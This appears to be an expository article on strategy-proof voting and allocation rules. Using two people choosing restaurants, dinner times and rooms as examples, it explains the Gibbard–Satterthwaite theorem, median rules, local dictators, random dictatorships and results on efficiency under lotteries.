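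The three votes are connected because, under a strategy-proof rule, the winner at any profile must also win both of its pair votes. Demuynck (2026) gives the reason in *Gibbard Satterthwaite theorem*, in a proof for two agents. If an agent moves one outcome up and changes nothing else, the result either stays the same or becomes that outcome. So if Thai wins and an agent moves French down to last place, Thai still wins. Otherwise, moving French back up would change the result to Thai, when it could only change to French.

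Suppose Ann decides between Thai and Indian and between French and Thai, while Bob decides between Indian and French. If Ann ranks them French, Thai, Indian and Bob ranks them Indian, French, Thai, then Thai beats Indian, Indian beats French, and French beats Thai, so no restaurant can win. By Arrow's theorem, 62 of the 64 combinations of pair votes produce a cycle like this at some profile, and the other two are the dictatorships. With two outcomes there is only one pair vote, so no cycle can arise.

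### Why can't they compromise?

Ann and Bob might find it more disappointing that the planner can never book a restaurant that both of them rank second. Suppose Ann's ranking is TIF and Bob's is FIT, and the planner books Indian. If we let each of them move Indian to last place, there are four profiles:

| | Bob reports FIT | Bob reports FTI |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann reports TIF** | Indian | must be Thai |
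| **Ann reports TFI** | must be French | neither works |

Suppose the planner books Indian when Ann reports TIF and Bob reports FIT. If Ann reports TFI instead, Indian is inefficient because both prefer French. The planner must then book French, since booking Thai would reward Ann for moving Indian down. Likewise, if only Bob moves Indian down, the planner must book Thai. If both rank Indian last, Indian is inefficient again, so the planner must choose Thai or French. If the planner books Thai, Bob can get French by reporting FIT. If the planner books French, Ann can get Thai by reporting TIF.

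This certificate uses four incentive constraints. Each agent's favourite stays the same throughout the table, and the only lies are about how good the compromise is. Some agent always has a reason either to hide a willingness to accept Indian or to feign one. Endriss calls the theorem most baffling in the case of two voters and three alternatives, and it is odd that so few possible reports leave no room for compromise.

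### Do agents really have every ranking?

The theorem assumes that the planner can't rule out any ranking. But people's tastes may follow patterns. For example, perhaps nobody who likes Thai food best would rank Indian food below French.

With three outcomes, this objection is as strong as it could be. Chatterjee and Sen (2014), in *Automated Reasoning in Social Choice Theory*, used a computer to check which sets of possible rankings force a dictator on every strategy-proof rule that respects a shared favourite, when all agents have the same set. They found that only the full set of six does. If the planner can rule out even one ranking for both agents, some such rule has no dictator. The objection is weaker with more outcomes, because a set can force a dictator even if its size grows only in proportion to the number of outcomes, while the total number of rankings grows much faster.

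In the compromise example, both lies put Indian last. If the planner knew that nobody ranked Indian last, and rejected any report that did so, neither lie would be available. But the planner has to be certain, because the theorem depends on which rankings are possible, however rare they are.

### Are the lies common enough to matter?

A rule fails to be strategy-proof if it breaks even one of the 360 constraints, which seems harsh. Suppose the planner books Ann's favourite unless she reports TIF and Bob reports ITF, in which case the planner books Indian. This rule is efficient and has no dictator, and only three lies help the person telling them. If Ann's true ranking is TIF and Bob reports ITF, she gains by reporting TFI. If Ann reports TIF, Bob gains by reporting ITF when his true ranking is IFT or FIT. A planner could reasonably accept that, but the rule differs from a dictatorship by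 Ann at only one of the 36 pairs of reports.

The points rule from the beginning, with two points for a first place and one for a second, treats Ann and Bob alike. It breaks 14 of the 360 constraints, or about 4 per cent. Each of these 14 successful lies occurs at a different profile, so one of the two agents could gain by lying at 14 of the 36 profiles. *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (2011) shows more generally that if a rule for three outcomes is far from being a dictatorship and far from using only two of the outcomes, a random lie by a random voter succeeds with non-negligible probability.

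Even so, an agent has to know or guess the other reports to find the right lie. Vlek lists ignorance, integrity and stupidity as reasons why people may not lie when they could. This is a fair reply if the planner only worries about wrong results. Dasgupta and Maskin also want strategy-proofness so that voters don't have to study one another. Working out one's own opinion of the candidates is hard enough, and under a rule that sometimes rewards lies, a careful voter must also think about what everybody else will do, even if they end up reporting honestly.

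### Would ratings work better than rankings?

A ranking contains little information, so the planner might instead ask Ann and Bob to rate each of the three restaurants from 1 to 10 and book the one with the highest total. Each of them then has 1,000 possible reports instead of six.

Suppose ties go to the restaurant that comes first in the alphabet, and Ann ranks Thai first, Indian second and French last. If Bob gives French 10, Indian 5 and Thai 1, Ann can't get Thai, because even if she gives it 10 and French 1, they tie at 11 and French wins. The best she can get is Indian, and only if she rates it 7 or more. But if Bob gives Indian 10, Thai 5 and French 1, she can get Thai, provided she rates Indian 4 or less. No rating of Indian is best in both cases, so Ann has no dominant strategy, however strong her preferences are.

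Gibbard proved that every straightforward game form with at least three possible outcomes has a dictator. A game form consists of the strategies open to each player and the outcome that each combination of strategies produces. Miller (2007), in *Power in Game Forms*, describes game forms as games without any information about what the players want. Rating sheets, vetoes in turn and several rounds of bargaining all count, as long as chance plays no part. Gibbard called a game form straightforward if every player has a dominant strategy for every possible ranking of the outcomes. A dictator, in his sense, is a player who can bring about any of the possible outcomes whatever the others do.

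The proof uses the revelation principle to turn the game form into a strategy-proof voting rule. This rule has the same possible outcomes as the game form, because when all players most want the same possible outcome, their dominant strategies produce it. So the rule has a dictator, who also dictates in the original game form.

Strength of feeling makes no difference here because the outcomes are certain. Whatever Bob reports, Ann can compare any two of her own reports by knowing only which of the resulting restaurants she prefers. Gibbard's 1973 theorem does not cover schemes that use chance, where strength of feeling can matter.

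## Which small problems allow more than a dictator?

The proof for three restaurants assumed that Ann and Bob might rank the restaurants in any order and that they had to eat in the same place. If the planner can rule out some rankings, or if each agent cares only about their own part of the outcome, there can be several strategy-proof and efficient rules, even without payments or chance.

### Three outcomes in a line

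Suppose Ann and Bob have settled on a restaurant, and the planner now has to book a table for six, seven or eight o'clock. Someone whose favourite time is six will usually prefer seven to eight, and someone whose favourite is eight will usually prefer seven to six. Such preferences are single-peaked, which means that the outcomes lie along a line and an agent likes them less and less as one moves away from the agent's favourite in either direction. Duncan Black introduced the idea in 1948. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (Elkind, Lackner and Peters, 2022) gives the example of a politician whose favourite income tax rate is 20 per cent, and who it would be surprising to find preferring 70 per cent to 40.

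When the possible times are six, seven and eight, a ranking is single-peaked if it doesn't put seven last. Four of the six rankings qualify: 6-7-8, 7-6-8, 7-8-6 and 8-7-6. Ann and Bob therefore have 16 possible profiles, with 96 incentive constraints. At six profiles they share a favourite, which is the only efficient time. At eight profiles exactly one of them wants seven, and only their two favourites are efficient. At the other two profiles, one wants six and the other wants eight, and all three times are efficient. So there are 2⁸ × 3² = 2,304 efficient rules, and nine of them are strategy-proof.

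These nine differ only in the time the planner books when the favourites are at opposite ends. Let that time be $x$ when Ann wants six and Bob wants eight, and $y$ when Ann wants eight and Bob wants six.

Suppose Bob wants eight. Ann's option set is the set of times she can get by varying her report. It contains eight, because efficiency requires eight when both want it. If she wants six she gets $x$, so $x$ is the earliest time in the set. The set also has no gaps. If it contained six and eight but not seven, Ann would get six when her ranking is 7-6-8, although both she and Bob prefer seven. So when Bob wants eight, Ann gets the time she likes best between $x$ and eight. By the same argument with early and late reversed, when Bob wants six, she gets the time she likes best between six and $y$.

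Now suppose Bob wants seven. If Ann does too, they eat at seven. If Ann wants six, then by the same argument with their roles swapped, Bob's option set runs from six to $x$, so he gets seven unless $x$ is six. If Ann wants eight, his option set runs from $y$ to eight, so he gets seven unless $y$ is eight.

The two choices $x$ and $y$ therefore determine the outcome at all 16 profiles, which gives 3 × 3 = 9 rules. All nine are strategy-proof, because each agent always gets their best time from a set that depends only on the other's report.

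| Ann wants six, Bob eight | Ann wants eight, Bob six | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| six | eight | Ann decides |
| eight | six | Bob decides |
| six | six | The earlier favourite |
| seven | seven | Seven, unless both want six or both want eight |
| eight | eight | The later favourite |
| six | seven | Ann's favourite, but seven if only she wants eight |
| seven | eight | Ann's favourite, but seven if only she wants six |
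| seven | six | Bob's favourite, but seven if only he wants eight |
| eight | seven | Bob's favourite, but seven if only he wants six |

If the planner gives up efficiency, 15 more rules become available, as with the restaurants, so the total is 24 instead of 17.

### Median rules

Three of the nine rules treat Ann and Bob alike, namely those with $x = y$. If $t_A$ and $t_B$ are the two favourites and $c$ is the common value of $x$ and $y$, all three have the form

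$$f = \text{median}(t_A,\ t_B,\ c).$$

The median is the middle of the three times. The planner books the earlier favourite if $c$ is six and the later one if $c$ is eight. With $c$ at seven, the rule is the only one of the nine that treats early and late alike and favours neither agent.

In *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness* (1980), Hervé Moulin found the rules of this kind for any number of agents. On a line, the efficient and strategy-proof rules that treat $n$ agents alike choose the median of the agents' $n$ favourites and $n-1$ fixed outcomes. Economists often call the fixed outcomes phantom voters, because the rule counts them as if somebody had voted for them. Moulin considered only rules that depend on favourites alone, but *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences* (Weymark, 2011) shows that every efficient strategy-proof rule on a line has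 this property.

Weymark also writes out Moulin's formula for two agents who need not be treated alike. It has four fixed outcomes, and efficiency determines two of them. In the dinner example, what remains is

$$f = \min\{\max(t_A, x),\ \max(t_B, y),\ \max(t_A, t_B)\},$$

where a later time counts as larger. For more agents, the general formula has one fixed outcome for every group of agents, as *Obvious group manipulations in voting* (2026) sets out. If Cat joins Ann and Bob for dinner, there are 129 efficient strategy-proof rules. Six of them treat all three people alike, including the rule that books the median of their three favourites.

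An agent can't gain by lying under the median rule, because if a lie moves the median at all, it moves it away from what the agent wants. Suppose Ann wants six and the planner is about to book seven. Asking for an earlier time changes nothing, because her request is already below the median. Asking for a later time can leave the booking at seven or move it to eight, but can't make it earlier. Elkind and colleagues add that groups can't gain by lying together either.

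Booking the average of the two favourites, rounded down to a full hour, is not strategy-proof. It gives the same results as the median rule with seven as the fixed time, except when one favourite is six and the other seven. Then the planner books six, and the person who wants seven can get it by asking for eight.

### Which lie has disappeared?

Under the median rule with seven fixed, Ann can get six or seven when Bob wants six, but she can't get eight. A strategy-proof rule for three restaurants could not limit her like this, because Bob might rank the best option left to her last. With dinner times, that would mean ranking six first, eight second and seven last. If Ann wanted eight, they would eat at seven, and Bob would do better to ask for eight himself.

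Bob can still ask for eight when he wants six, but he can no longer gain from it. His ranking must be 6-7-8, so seven is his second choice and asking for eight would get him his last. The two lies that ruled out a compromise between the restaurants are also impossible, because both require ranking the compromise last.

More generally, a restriction allows a rule without a dictator whenever there are outcomes $a$ and $b$ such that anyone who ranks $a$ first must rank $b$ second. Panda, Pramanik and Saxena (2025) call this the unique seconds property in *Local Strategy-proofness and Dictatorship* and use it to build a rule. Ann gets her favourite unless it is $a$, in which case Bob chooses between $a$ and $b$. Ann can't gain by lying, since the worst she can get is her second choice, $b$, and she would only prefer $a$, which Bob has rejected. In the dinner example, six is $a$ and seven is $b$,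 and this is the rule in the table that gives Ann her favourite but requires Bob's agreement for six.

This also explains Chatterjee and Sen's computer result that dropping any one of the six rankings of three outcomes is enough to allow a non-dictatorial rule. Each outcome comes first in exactly two rankings, which differ in their second choice. If one of them is dropped, that outcome has only one possible runner-up.

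With four outcomes, removing rankings does not always make a non-dictatorial rule possible. Panda and colleagues arrange four outcomes in a circle, and each agent starts at a favourite and ranks the others by going round in one direction or the other. This allows eight of the 24 rankings, the same number as single-peakedness on a line. Yet on the circle, a strategy-proof rule that always chooses a favourite shared by all agents must have a dictator, while on the line there are 16 efficient strategy-proof rules for two agents. On the circle each outcome has two possible runners-up, whereas the outcomes at the ends of the line have only one. *A Taxonomy of Non-dictatorial Unidimensional Domains* proves that, under two further conditions on the set of rankings, having an outcome with only one possible runner-up is necessary as well as sufficient for escaping dictatorship. Nobody has found a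 complete description of the sets that force a dictator.

### What if the line is wrong?

The planner has to know the line in advance. Knowing only that Ann's and Bob's rankings fit some line isn't enough, because any two rankings of three outcomes do. Ann and Bob have at most two different last choices, so we can put an outcome that neither ranks last in the middle. All 36 restaurant profiles are therefore single-peaked in this weak sense. For this reason, Elkind and colleagues think it more natural to fix one line that everybody knows and require reports to conform to it.

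The assumption can also be false, and one unforeseen ranking can destroy both strategy-proofness and efficiency. Suppose Ann has a phone call at seven, so that her true ranking is 6-8-7, and Bob wants eight. Under the median rule with seven fixed, Ann gets seven, her last choice, if she honestly asks for six, but she gets eight if she asks for eight. Seven is also inefficient, because both of them prefer eight. If Bob has a call at seven too and his ranking is 8-6-7, the rule picks the worst time for both of them when both are honest. A planner who asks only for their favourite times won't notice these problems.

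Single-peakedness is quite plausible for times, temperatures and tax rates, but restaurants have no obvious order. Even when the assumption holds, the rules ignore how much the agents care. With seven as the fixed time, the planner books seven if Ann slightly prefers six to seven and Bob would hate to eat at six. The planner would also book seven if Ann cared a great deal and Bob hardly at all.

### Two people and three rooms

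When everyone must live with the same outcome, giving Ann what she wants often means denying Bob what he wants. There is less conflict if each of them gets something of their own. Suppose they move into a house with an attic, a garden room and a street room. Each of them takes one room and the third stays empty. Each can have any of the six strict rankings of the rooms, and neither cares which room the other gets.

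If the two people have different favourites, efficiency requires the planner to give each person their favourite. If they have the same favourite, one must get it and the other must get their second choice, which leaves two efficient assignments. They share a favourite at 12 of the 36 profiles, so there are 2¹² = 4,096 efficient rules.

When Ann and Bob both like the attic best, who gets it under a strategy-proof rule can't depend on how they rank the other two rooms. Suppose Ann gets it at one such profile. If Bob changes his second choice, he still can't get the attic, or he could have gained by lying at the first profile. If Ann changes hers, she must keep the attic, or she would gain by giving her earlier report. The planner therefore chooses, for each of the three rooms, who gets it when both like it best, which gives 2³ = 8 rules.

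All eight are strategy-proof. For example, if Ann has priority for the attic and both like it best, Bob gets his favourite of the other two rooms. He can't do better by lying, because he can't get the attic while Ann is asking for it.

In two of the eight rules, the same person has priority for all three rooms and so always gets a favourite. In the other six, one person has priority for two rooms and the other person for one. These six rules work like ownership with free exchange. If Ann owns the attic and the street room and Bob owns the garden room, each can keep what they own, and they swap if each prefers a room that belongs to the other.

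### Counting rules by the impossible combinations

Root and Ahn (2020), in *Incentives and Efficiency in Constrained Allocation Mechanisms*, extend this reasoning to every problem in which two agents each receive something and care only about what they get. They start with the pairs of things the agents might want, one for each agent. A pair is feasible if the planner can give both agents their item in the pair. In the house example, the infeasible pairs are the three in which Ann and Bob get the same room.

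If the two agents' favourites form a feasible pair, an efficient rule grants both. If the pair is infeasible, Root and Ahn prove that a strategy-proof and efficient rule must make one agent the "local dictator" for that pair. The local dictator gets their favourite, and the other agent gets their most preferred option compatible with it. The local dictator can differ from pair to pair, but the choice can't depend on how either agent ranks anything below their favourite.

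Two infeasible pairs must have the same local dictator if they give Ann the same thing or give Bob the same thing. Suppose Ann wants $a$, which is incompatible with both $b$ and $b'$, and she is the local dictator when Bob wants $b$, but Bob is the local dictator when he wants $b'$. If Bob ranks $b$ first and $b'$ second, he gets something worse than both by being honest, because Ann gets $a$. If he claims that $b'$ is his favourite, he becomes the local dictator and gets $b'$.

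To count the rules, we first leave out anything that an agent could never receive. We then draw a dot for every infeasible pair and connect two dots if the pairs agree on what Ann gets or on what Bob gets. Dots linked by a chain of connections form a connected part and must share a local dictator, but different parts may have different local dictators. Root and Ahn show that every way of assigning a local dictator to each part gives a strategy-proof and efficient rule, so if there are $Y$ connected parts, there are exactly $2^Y$ rules.

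This framework also covers joint decisions, such as when the planner books one restaurant for both Ann and Bob. We treat each of them as receiving a restaurant, and only pairs in which both receive the same one are feasible. The six infeasible pairs form a ring. Writing Ann's restaurant first, we can go from Thai–Indian to Thai–French, Indian–French, Indian–Thai, French–Thai, French–Indian and back to Thai–Indian, changing one person's restaurant at each step. The infeasible pairs are therefore all in one connected part, so one person must be the local dictator everywhere, which is the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem for two agents.

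With two kitchen colours, the only infeasible pairs are red–blue and blue–red. They have nothing in common, so there are two parts and four rules. If Ann is the local dictator at red–blue and Bob at blue–red, the kitchen is red whenever either of them wants red. The same method gives the counts for other small problems:

| What two agents receive | Infeasible pairs | Connected parts | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
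| The same colour, from two | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| The same restaurant, from three | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Different rooms, from three | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Different rooms, from three, and one of them must take the garden room | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Any division of two rooms, including both or neither | 7 | 1 | 2 |

The number of outcomes does not explain these differences. There are six ways to give Ann and Bob different rooms but only three restaurants, and the rooms allow four times as many rules as the restaurants do.

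In the fourth row, suppose a dog sleeps in the garden room and either Ann or Bob has to stay with it. Ann can no longer take the attic while Bob takes the street room, or the other way round. Excluding these two allocations links the conflict over the attic to the conflict over the street room, so the same person must have priority for both. Root and Ahn give a similar example in which an economics department and a business school hire from four candidates. Requiring at least one of them to hire one of two junior candidates cuts the number of rules from 16 to eight.

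In the last row, Ann and Bob may rank the four bundles in any order, and one of them may end up with both rooms. Ann's wish for both rooms conflicts with Bob's wish for either one, so the rooms can't be assigned independently. The only rules left let one person choose first and give the other the best of what remains.

### What does the room result leave out?

The result assumes that Ann does not care which room Bob gets. If Bob plays the drums, she may prefer the attic with him in the garden room to the attic with him in the street room. If Ann and Bob could rank the six ways of assigning the rooms in any strict order, this would be a common decision with six outcomes, and every efficient strategy-proof rule would again be a dictatorship. The result also assumes that nobody is indifferent between two rooms. As on the line, the rules ignore how strong the agents' preferences are.

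The count is for two agents only. Root and Ahn say that there is no similarly neat description for three or more agents, and that the full set of efficient strategy-proof rules is unknown even for assigning one house to each person. They also require that no group can gain by lying together, which lets them check a rule two agents at a time. Matching people into pairs as roommates is then as restrictive as assigning bundles: every rule that meets these conditions lets people choose one after another, although who chooses next may depend on the earlier choices.

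None of the eight rules is fair, because none treats Ann and Bob alike. Even when their rankings are identical, one of them gets the favourite room and the other doesn't. The planner can't divide the priorities equally either, because there are three rooms and one person must have priority for at least two. On the line, the planner could treat the two alike by booking a time in the middle, but there is no middle outcome when both people want the attic most.

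## Does choosing by lottery help?

A lottery can at least make the planner fair. If Ann and Bob both like the attic best, the planner can toss a coin to decide who has priority. The planner can also toss a coin for dinner and book the winner's favourite restaurant. Neither of them has a reason to lie, because the planner uses only the winner's report and books the restaurant it ranks first. Economists call this rule a random dictatorship. The coin may be biased, but the bias can't depend on what people report.

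Whether a person can gain by lying under such a rule depends on how they compare lotteries. Economists usually assume that each person assigns every outcome a number, called its utility, and prefers the lottery with the higher average utility. If Ann's utility is 1 for Thai, 0.6 for Indian and 0 for French, she prefers Indian for certain to an even chance of Thai or French, which has an average utility of 0.5. Another person with the same ranking might value Indian at 0.3 and prefer the even chance.

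### Gibbard's theorem for lotteries

In *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, Gibbard (1977) studied rules that turn people's strict rankings of the outcomes into a lottery. He counted a rule as strategy-proof only if no lie can raise anyone's expected utility, for any utilities that fit their true ranking. A lottery is ex post efficient if it gives no probability to an outcome when everybody prefers some other outcome. With three or more outcomes, the only strategy-proof rules that always choose ex post efficient lotteries are random dictatorships, a result that Gibbard credits to Hugo Sonnenschein.

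It follows from a more general theorem, which states that every strategy-proof rule of this kind amounts to drawing at random from a set of simpler rules. Under each simpler rule, either only one person's report matters or only two fixed outcomes can win. For example, the planner could draw two of the three restaurants at random and let Ann and Bob vote between them, tossing a coin if they disagree. Lying can only hurt, since a vote matters only between the two restaurants drawn. But if both of them rank Thai first, Indian second and French last, there is a one in three chance that Thai isn't drawn and they eat Indian food.

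Efficiency excludes all rules that only ever choose between two fixed outcomes, because everybody may prefer a third. It also means that a rule based on one person's report must pick that person's favourite, because the others might have the same ranking, and then everybody would prefer her favourite to any other outcome.

The case of two people and three restaurants shows directly why a compromise gets no chance. If Ann swaps her second and third choices in her report, the probability of her first choice must stay the same. Otherwise, if she cared about almost nothing except getting her first choice, she would always submit the report that made it more likely, even when it was false.

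Suppose Ann reports TIF and Bob reports FIT, and the planner books Thai with probability $a$, French with probability $b$ and Indian otherwise. If Ann moves Indian to last place, both now prefer French to Indian, so Indian gets probability 0. Thai keeps probability $a$, and French gets $1-a$. If Bob then moves Indian to last place too, French keeps $1-a$. If Bob instead changes his report first, French keeps $b$, Indian gets probability 0, and Thai gets $1-b$, which it keeps when Ann changes hers. Both orders end with the same two reports, so French must end with the same probability in each, which means $1-a=b$. Indian therefore had probability 0 under the original reports.

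Without lotteries, there are two efficient strategy-proof rules for the restaurants. With them, there is one for every value of $a$ from 0 to 1, and the rule with $a = ½$ treats Ann and Bob alike.

### Waste before the draw

Suppose Indian is worth 0.9 to both Ann and Bob, and each values their favourite at 1 and the other's favourite at 0. The coin toss is worth 0.5 to each, so both would much rather have Indian for certain. But the coin toss is ex post efficient, because once the planner has booked Thai or French, any change would leave one of them worse off.

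A lottery is ex ante efficient if, given everyone's utilities, no other lottery is better for all of them. "Ex ante" here means before the draw, not before people know their own types. Gibbard proved that with three or more outcomes, a strategy-proof rule that always meets this stronger standard must have an ordinary dictator. If Ann's favourite wins with probability $a$ and Bob's wins otherwise, the lottery is worth $a$ to Ann and $1-a$ to Bob. Whenever $a$ is strictly between 0 and 1, Ann may value Indian at more than $a$ and Bob at more than $1-a$, so both prefer Indian for certain.

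The waste can be extreme in larger groups. Dutta, Peters and Sen (2005), in *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes*, imagine 1,000 voters who all have different favourites but share a second choice, which a random dictatorship would never pick.

Sometimes we don't even need utilities to detect waste. Echenique, Root and Sandomirskiy (2022), in *Efficiency in Random Resource Allocation and Social Choice*, give an example with three people and six outcomes:

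| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | a | x | b | y | c | z |
| Bob | b | z | c | x | a | y |
| Cat | c | y | a | z | b | x |

No outcome is worse than another for all three people, so every lottery is ex post efficient. But an equal chance of x, y or z gives each person their second, fourth or sixth choice, while an equal chance of a, b or c gives them their first, third or fifth. Everybody therefore prefers the lottery over a, b and c, whatever their utilities are.

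If rankings are strict, a random dictatorship never wastes welfare in this way. Each outcome's probability is the combined weight of the people who rank it first. A lottery that was better whatever people's utilities were would have to give each person's favourite at least as much probability. Since the favourites' probabilities already add up to 1, it would be the same lottery.

### A computer proof for people with ties

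When people may be indifferent, a randomly chosen dictator may have several favourites. The natural remedy is to put everybody in a random order. The first person narrows the options to their favourites, the next person narrows those further, and so on. This is random serial dictatorship, and it can be wasteful even by the test that ignores utilities. In an example from Brandl, Brandt and colleagues (2016), in *Proving the Incompatibility of Efficiency and Strategyproofness via SMT Solving*, translated here into restaurants, four people have these preferences:

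| | Likes best | Then | Likes least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Thai and French | | Indian and Greek |
| Bob | Indian and Greek | | Thai and French |
| Cat | Thai and Greek | Indian | French |
| Dan | Indian and French | Thai | Greek |

Of the 24 possible orders, seven lead to Thai food, seven to Indian, five to French and five to Greek. For example, if Ann goes first and Dan second, the group eats French food. Everybody has a 50% chance of getting a favourite. They would have the same chance if the planner tossed a coin between Thai and Indian, but then Cat would never have to eat French food, Dan would never have to eat Greek, and Ann and Bob would be no worse off.

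Brandl and colleagues proved that no other rule solves this problem while treating everyone equally. When there are at least four agents and four outcomes, and agents may be indifferent between outcomes, no rule that treats the agents alike and the outcomes alike is both efficient and strategy-proof. The theorem is strong because both requirements are mild. A rule is inefficient only if some other lottery is better for someone and worse for nobody, whatever their utilities are. It fails strategy-proofness only if some lie benefits the liar under every set of utilities that fits their true preferences. Gibbard used a stricter requirement, under which a rule fails if a lie helps for even one such set.

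The theorem doesn't apply to Ann and Bob's dinner. Random serial dictatorship meets all the requirements when there are at most three outcomes, even if people are indifferent between some outcomes. It also meets them when there are three people and at most five outcomes. Brandl and colleagues left open whether the conflict remains if the rule is allowed to favour some outcomes over others.

It is enough to prove the theorem for exactly four agents and four outcomes. If a suitable rule existed for a larger problem, the planner could use it for a smaller one by adding outcomes that the original agents like least and agents who are indifferent among all outcomes.

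With ties allowed, four outcomes can be ranked in 75 ways, so four agents have 75⁴ = 31,640,625 profiles. Many of these differ only in the names of the agents or outcomes. A rule that treats all agents alike and all outcomes alike must give matching lotteries at such profiles, which leaves 60,865 to consider. The unknowns are the probabilities of the four outcomes at each of these profiles, whereas in Endriss's computer proof for rules without chance the unknowns were yes-or-no statements.

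The requirements then become combinations of simple inequalities:

- **Strategy-proofness.** For every lie, we compare the liar's chance of getting a favourite, the chance of getting at least a second choice, and so on down the ranking. Either honesty gives a strictly higher chance at some level, or the chances are equal at every level.
- **Efficiency.** Whether a lottery is wasteful depends only on which outcomes have a positive probability. In the example above, any lottery that can lead to both French and Greek is wasteful, so one of the two must have probability zero.

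Ordinary linear programming can't handle these conditions because they contain "or" and "one of". Brandl and colleagues instead used a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a program that searches for numbers satisfying inequalities joined by "and" and "or". Even 60,865 profiles were too many, so they started from the example above and included only profiles that small lies could reach from it. They counted breaking a tie as a lie of size one and swapping two neighbouring outcomes as a lie of size two. With four lies in a row, of sizes up to one, two, one and two, the solver found a contradiction within a few minutes. With three lies, of sizes up to one, two and two, some rule still satisfied all the conditions.

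They then had a solver reduce the conditions to 94, concerning 47 profiles, that cannot all hold together but become consistent if any one is dropped. This set proves the impossibility, but it is tedious to check by hand. They translated it into a proof of about 400 lines for Isabelle, a program that checks every logical step, so nobody needs to trust the solver.

### Reporting utilities as well as rankings

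Gibbard's rules use only rankings, so they can't distinguish a person who values Indian at 0.9 from one who values it at 0.1. In an unpublished 1980 paper, Aanund Hylland let people report their utilities. If there are at least three outcomes and the rule must always choose a shared favourite, random dictatorships are still the only strategy-proof rules. Dutta and colleagues give a simpler proof. They set the utility of each person's favourite to 1 and that of the worst outcome to 0, and assume that everyone has a single favourite.

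The theorem depends in part on allowing far-fetched preferences, like those of Ann above, who cares about almost nothing but Thai food. Dutta and colleagues show that other rules become possible if the utilities of any two outcomes that a person doesn't like equally must differ by some minimum amount. But as this minimum shrinks toward zero, the probabilities under these rules approach those of a random dictatorship at every profile where they converge.

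Restricting the possible preferences much more severely doesn't help if the planner insists on ex ante efficiency. Schummer (1999) showed that strategy-proofness then requires a dictator even when only two people divide a good between their own consumption and a shared project. His proof, which appears in the thesis *Strategy-proof Allocation for Restricted Economic Domains* (Schummer, 1997), also works for a choice between three restaurants.

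Suppose everybody knows that Ann's ranking is TIF and Bob's is FIT. The planner knows everything except their utilities for Indian, $t_A$ and $t_B$, which can be any numbers strictly between 0 and 1. The total utility is 1 for Thai, 1 for French, and $t_A + t_B$ for Indian.

If $t_A + t_B$ is above 1, an ex ante efficient lottery never mixes Thai and French. For example, if $t_A = 0.9$ and $t_B = 0.4$, a coin toss between them is worth 0.5 to each person, while a 70 per cent chance of Indian and a 30 per cent chance of French is worth 0.63 to Ann and 0.58 to Bob. The efficient lotteries therefore form a line from Thai for certain, through Indian for certain, to French for certain. Ann prefers to be closer to the Thai end whatever $t_A$ is, and Bob prefers to be closer to the French end whatever $t_B$ is. Each would make whichever report moved the lottery in their preferred direction, so a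 strategy-proof rule must choose the same lottery, H, whenever $t_A + t_B$ is above 1.

If $t_A + t_B$ is below 1, an efficient lottery never picks Indian, only Thai or French. Ann and Bob again have opposite preferences between these two, so the rule must choose the same lottery, L, for all such values of $t_A$ and $t_B$.

Whatever Ann's true utility $t_A$ for Indian is, Bob can make a report for which the planner chooses H if she is honest and L if she claims a lower utility. He can also make one for which the planner chooses L if she is honest and H if she claims a higher utility. Lying must not benefit her in either case, so H and L must be worth the same to her for every possible $t_A$. L never leads to Indian, so its value to her doesn't depend on $t_A$. The value of H can't depend on $t_A$ either, so H never leads to Indian. H then gives Thai the same probability as L does. Since an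 efficient H can't mix Thai and French, the planner always books Thai or always books French, so Ann or Bob is a dictator.

### Probability as money

When Ann's and Bob's rankings are opposite, all three restaurants are Pareto efficient, so ex post efficiency in Gibbard's sense excludes nothing. The planner can then look for a rule that gets close to the highest total utility. *Efficient compromising* (Börgers and Postl 2009) studies this problem. It assumes that $t_A$ and $t_B$ are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, that every value between 0 and 1 is possible, and that everybody knows the distribution. It uses the weaker Bayesian standard, under which honesty only has to be best on average.

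Couples rarely pay each other to settle where to eat, but Ann can pay for a compromise by giving up some of her chance of Thai. If the planner raised the chance of Indian only at the expense of French, she would always claim to love Indian. If it also costs her some chance of Thai, she will pay only if she likes Indian enough. Börgers and Postl take an even chance of Thai or French as the starting point and define

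$$m_A = ½ - P(\text{Thai}), \qquad m_B = ½ - P(\text{French}), \qquad P(\text{Indian}) = m_A + m_B.$$

The chance of Indian is like a shared project to which Ann and Bob contribute probability instead of money. The comparison works because average utility rises in proportion to probability, just as utility rises in proportion to money under quasi-linear preferences. One difference is that nobody can give up or receive more than ½ in probability.

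To get the highest total, the planner should book Indian when $t_A + t_B$ is above 1 and one of the favourites when it is below 1. Börgers and Postl prove that no rule that does this gives both agents a reason to be honest, even on average. To see why, suppose that when Indian loses, the planner promises Ann a chance $1 - t_B$ of Thai and Bob a chance $1 - t_A$ of French. Ann gets $t_A$ if Indian wins and $1 - t_B$ if it doesn't. She prefers Indian exactly when $t_A + t_B$ is above 1, so honesty is a dominant strategy for her, and likewise for Bob. But the two chances add up to $2 - t_A - t_B$, which is more than 1 whenever Indian loses, so the planner can't keep both promises.

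If Indian is booked in the same cases, no other lottery that gives Ann and Bob a reason to be truthful can lower the average chances of Thai and French. The chance of Indian determines how Ann's average utility changes with $t_A$, because a slightly higher $t_A$ is worth more to her the more often Indian wins. Her average utility must also be 1 when $t_A$ is 1, since Indian is then as good as Thai and the planner almost always books it. Together these fix Ann's average chance of Thai, and the same reasoning fixes Bob's average chance of French. If all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely, the chances of Thai, Indian and French would have to add up to 7/6 on average, which is impossible.

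Börgers and Postl note that if the agents could use money, and nobody could refuse to take part, a rule that is honest on average could achieve the highest total. Here people can give up only a limited amount of probability, which prevents this. The theorem also holds if the planner gives Ann's utility more weight than Bob's. The planner would then never book French, so Bob would have no chance of French to give up. Börgers and Postl did not explore correlation between $t_A$ and $t_B$, which sometimes makes efficient rules possible when there is money.

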